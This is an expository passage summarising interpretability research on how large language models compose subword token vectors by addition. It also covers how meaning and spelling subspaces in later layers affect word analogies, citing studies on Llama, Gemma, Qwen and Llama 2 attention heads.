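Models constantly have to combine pieces of words, which raises the question of whether they do so by adding them. Peng, Chai and Søgaard (2025), in *Understanding Subword Compositionality of Large Language Models*, used 3,432 English words that six models store whole but that can also be built from two other tokens. *Limit*, for example, can be built from *li* and *mit*. The test works like this:

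1. Add the vectors of the two pieces.
2. Use 2,745 of the words to find the rotation that best turns the sums into the whole-word vectors.
3. Apply the rotation to the sums for the other 687 words, and check whether the nearest whole-word vector is the right one.

Rotation preserves sums, so the test allows *mit* to have a different vector inside words than it has alone, as long as the same rotation accounts for the change in every piece. The test therefore checks a weaker claim than *limit* = *li* + *mit*.

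Addition did better than multiplying the vectors or taking their absolute difference, in every model and at every layer. But the models differed greatly in how well it did:

- In Aya Expanse and Gemma 2, the rotated sums matched whole words well from the first layer to the last.
- Falcon and Qwen2.5 had good matches in the early layers, which became worse in the later ones.
- Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 had only moderate matches in the input table and almost none afterward.

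When the researchers fed both pieces to the model together and added the resulting vectors, the matches improved, and the Llama models did well in their middle layers. This suggests Llama combines pieces by processing them in context. *From Tokens to Words* (2024) similarly found that models combine the pieces of a word into a single internal vector, which can serve as a new token embedding without further training.

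The past-tense vector is an average over hundreds of verbs, while the token *ed* also appears in words where it isn't an ending. This difference may explain why Llama succeeded at reading *walk* plus past tense even though the result for its separate pieces was poor. Trager and colleagues found a similar gap in CLIP between ideal words and the vectors of real words.

Words with internal structure, such as *prepared* and *hotpot*, matched their sums better than roots such as *limit* did. This fits the linear-composition hypothesis, since *li* and *mit* contribute nothing to the meaning of *limit*. Roots may still match to some degree because of spelling, since token vectors also contain information about a word's form. For instance, Peng, Chai and Søgaard could predict a word's length from the sums far more often than chance.

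### Meaning and spelling in later layers

Language models also add vectors in the layers after the token embeddings. *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) found that adding a vector is often a key step when models name a capital city, capitalize a word or put a verb into the past tense.

The internal vectors at these layers, called hidden states, contain much more than a word's meaning. Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025), in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, suspected that this extra information disrupts analogies. They studied Llama 2, in which some attention heads (components that carry information from earlier text) copy meanings and others copy exact tokens. Each head applies a matrix to the vectors it copies. Summing the matrices of the 80 strongest meaning-copying heads gives a transformation that emphasizes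 meaning, and summing those of the token-copying heads gives one that emphasizes spelling.

The researchers put each word into a fixed phrase, such as "She travelled to Athens", and applied a transformation to the hidden state of its last token. For semantic analogies such as *Athens* − *Greece* + *China* = *Beijing*, the meaning transformation raised accuracy from 47% to 80%. The program searched only words in the same category, which makes the task easier than searching the whole vocabulary, but it could also return words from the question, which makes it harder.

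A linear transformation keeps an exact parallelogram exact and can bring an inexact one closer to exact. Suppose *king* − *man* − *queen* + *woman* is (0, 5), where the second coordinate reflects spelling. Shrinking that coordinate to a tenth of its size leaves (0, 0.5). The gain from 47% to 80% therefore suggests that much of the interaction lies outside the directions that carry meaning. These directions are a small part of the space, since Feucht and colleagues reduced the transformation from 4,096 dimensions to 256 without losing accuracy.

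The spelling transformation worked better than the meaning one for analogies such as *coding* − *code* + *dance* = *dancing*. Both transformations worked for plural nouns, but only the spelling one worked for verb forms such as *searches*, possibly because the *-s* marks agreement and adds no meaning. For adverbs, comparatives and superlatives, neither did better than the sum of all heads' matrices, so separating meaning from spelling didn't help.

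No transformation of this kind can capture opposites, because the offset from *possible* to *impossible* would have to equal the offset from *impossible* to *possible*, and a vector equals its own negative only if it is zero. The lower accuracy for *-ing* forms, including *dancing*, is harder to explain. Wrong answers were often words from the question, as they were for word2vec.
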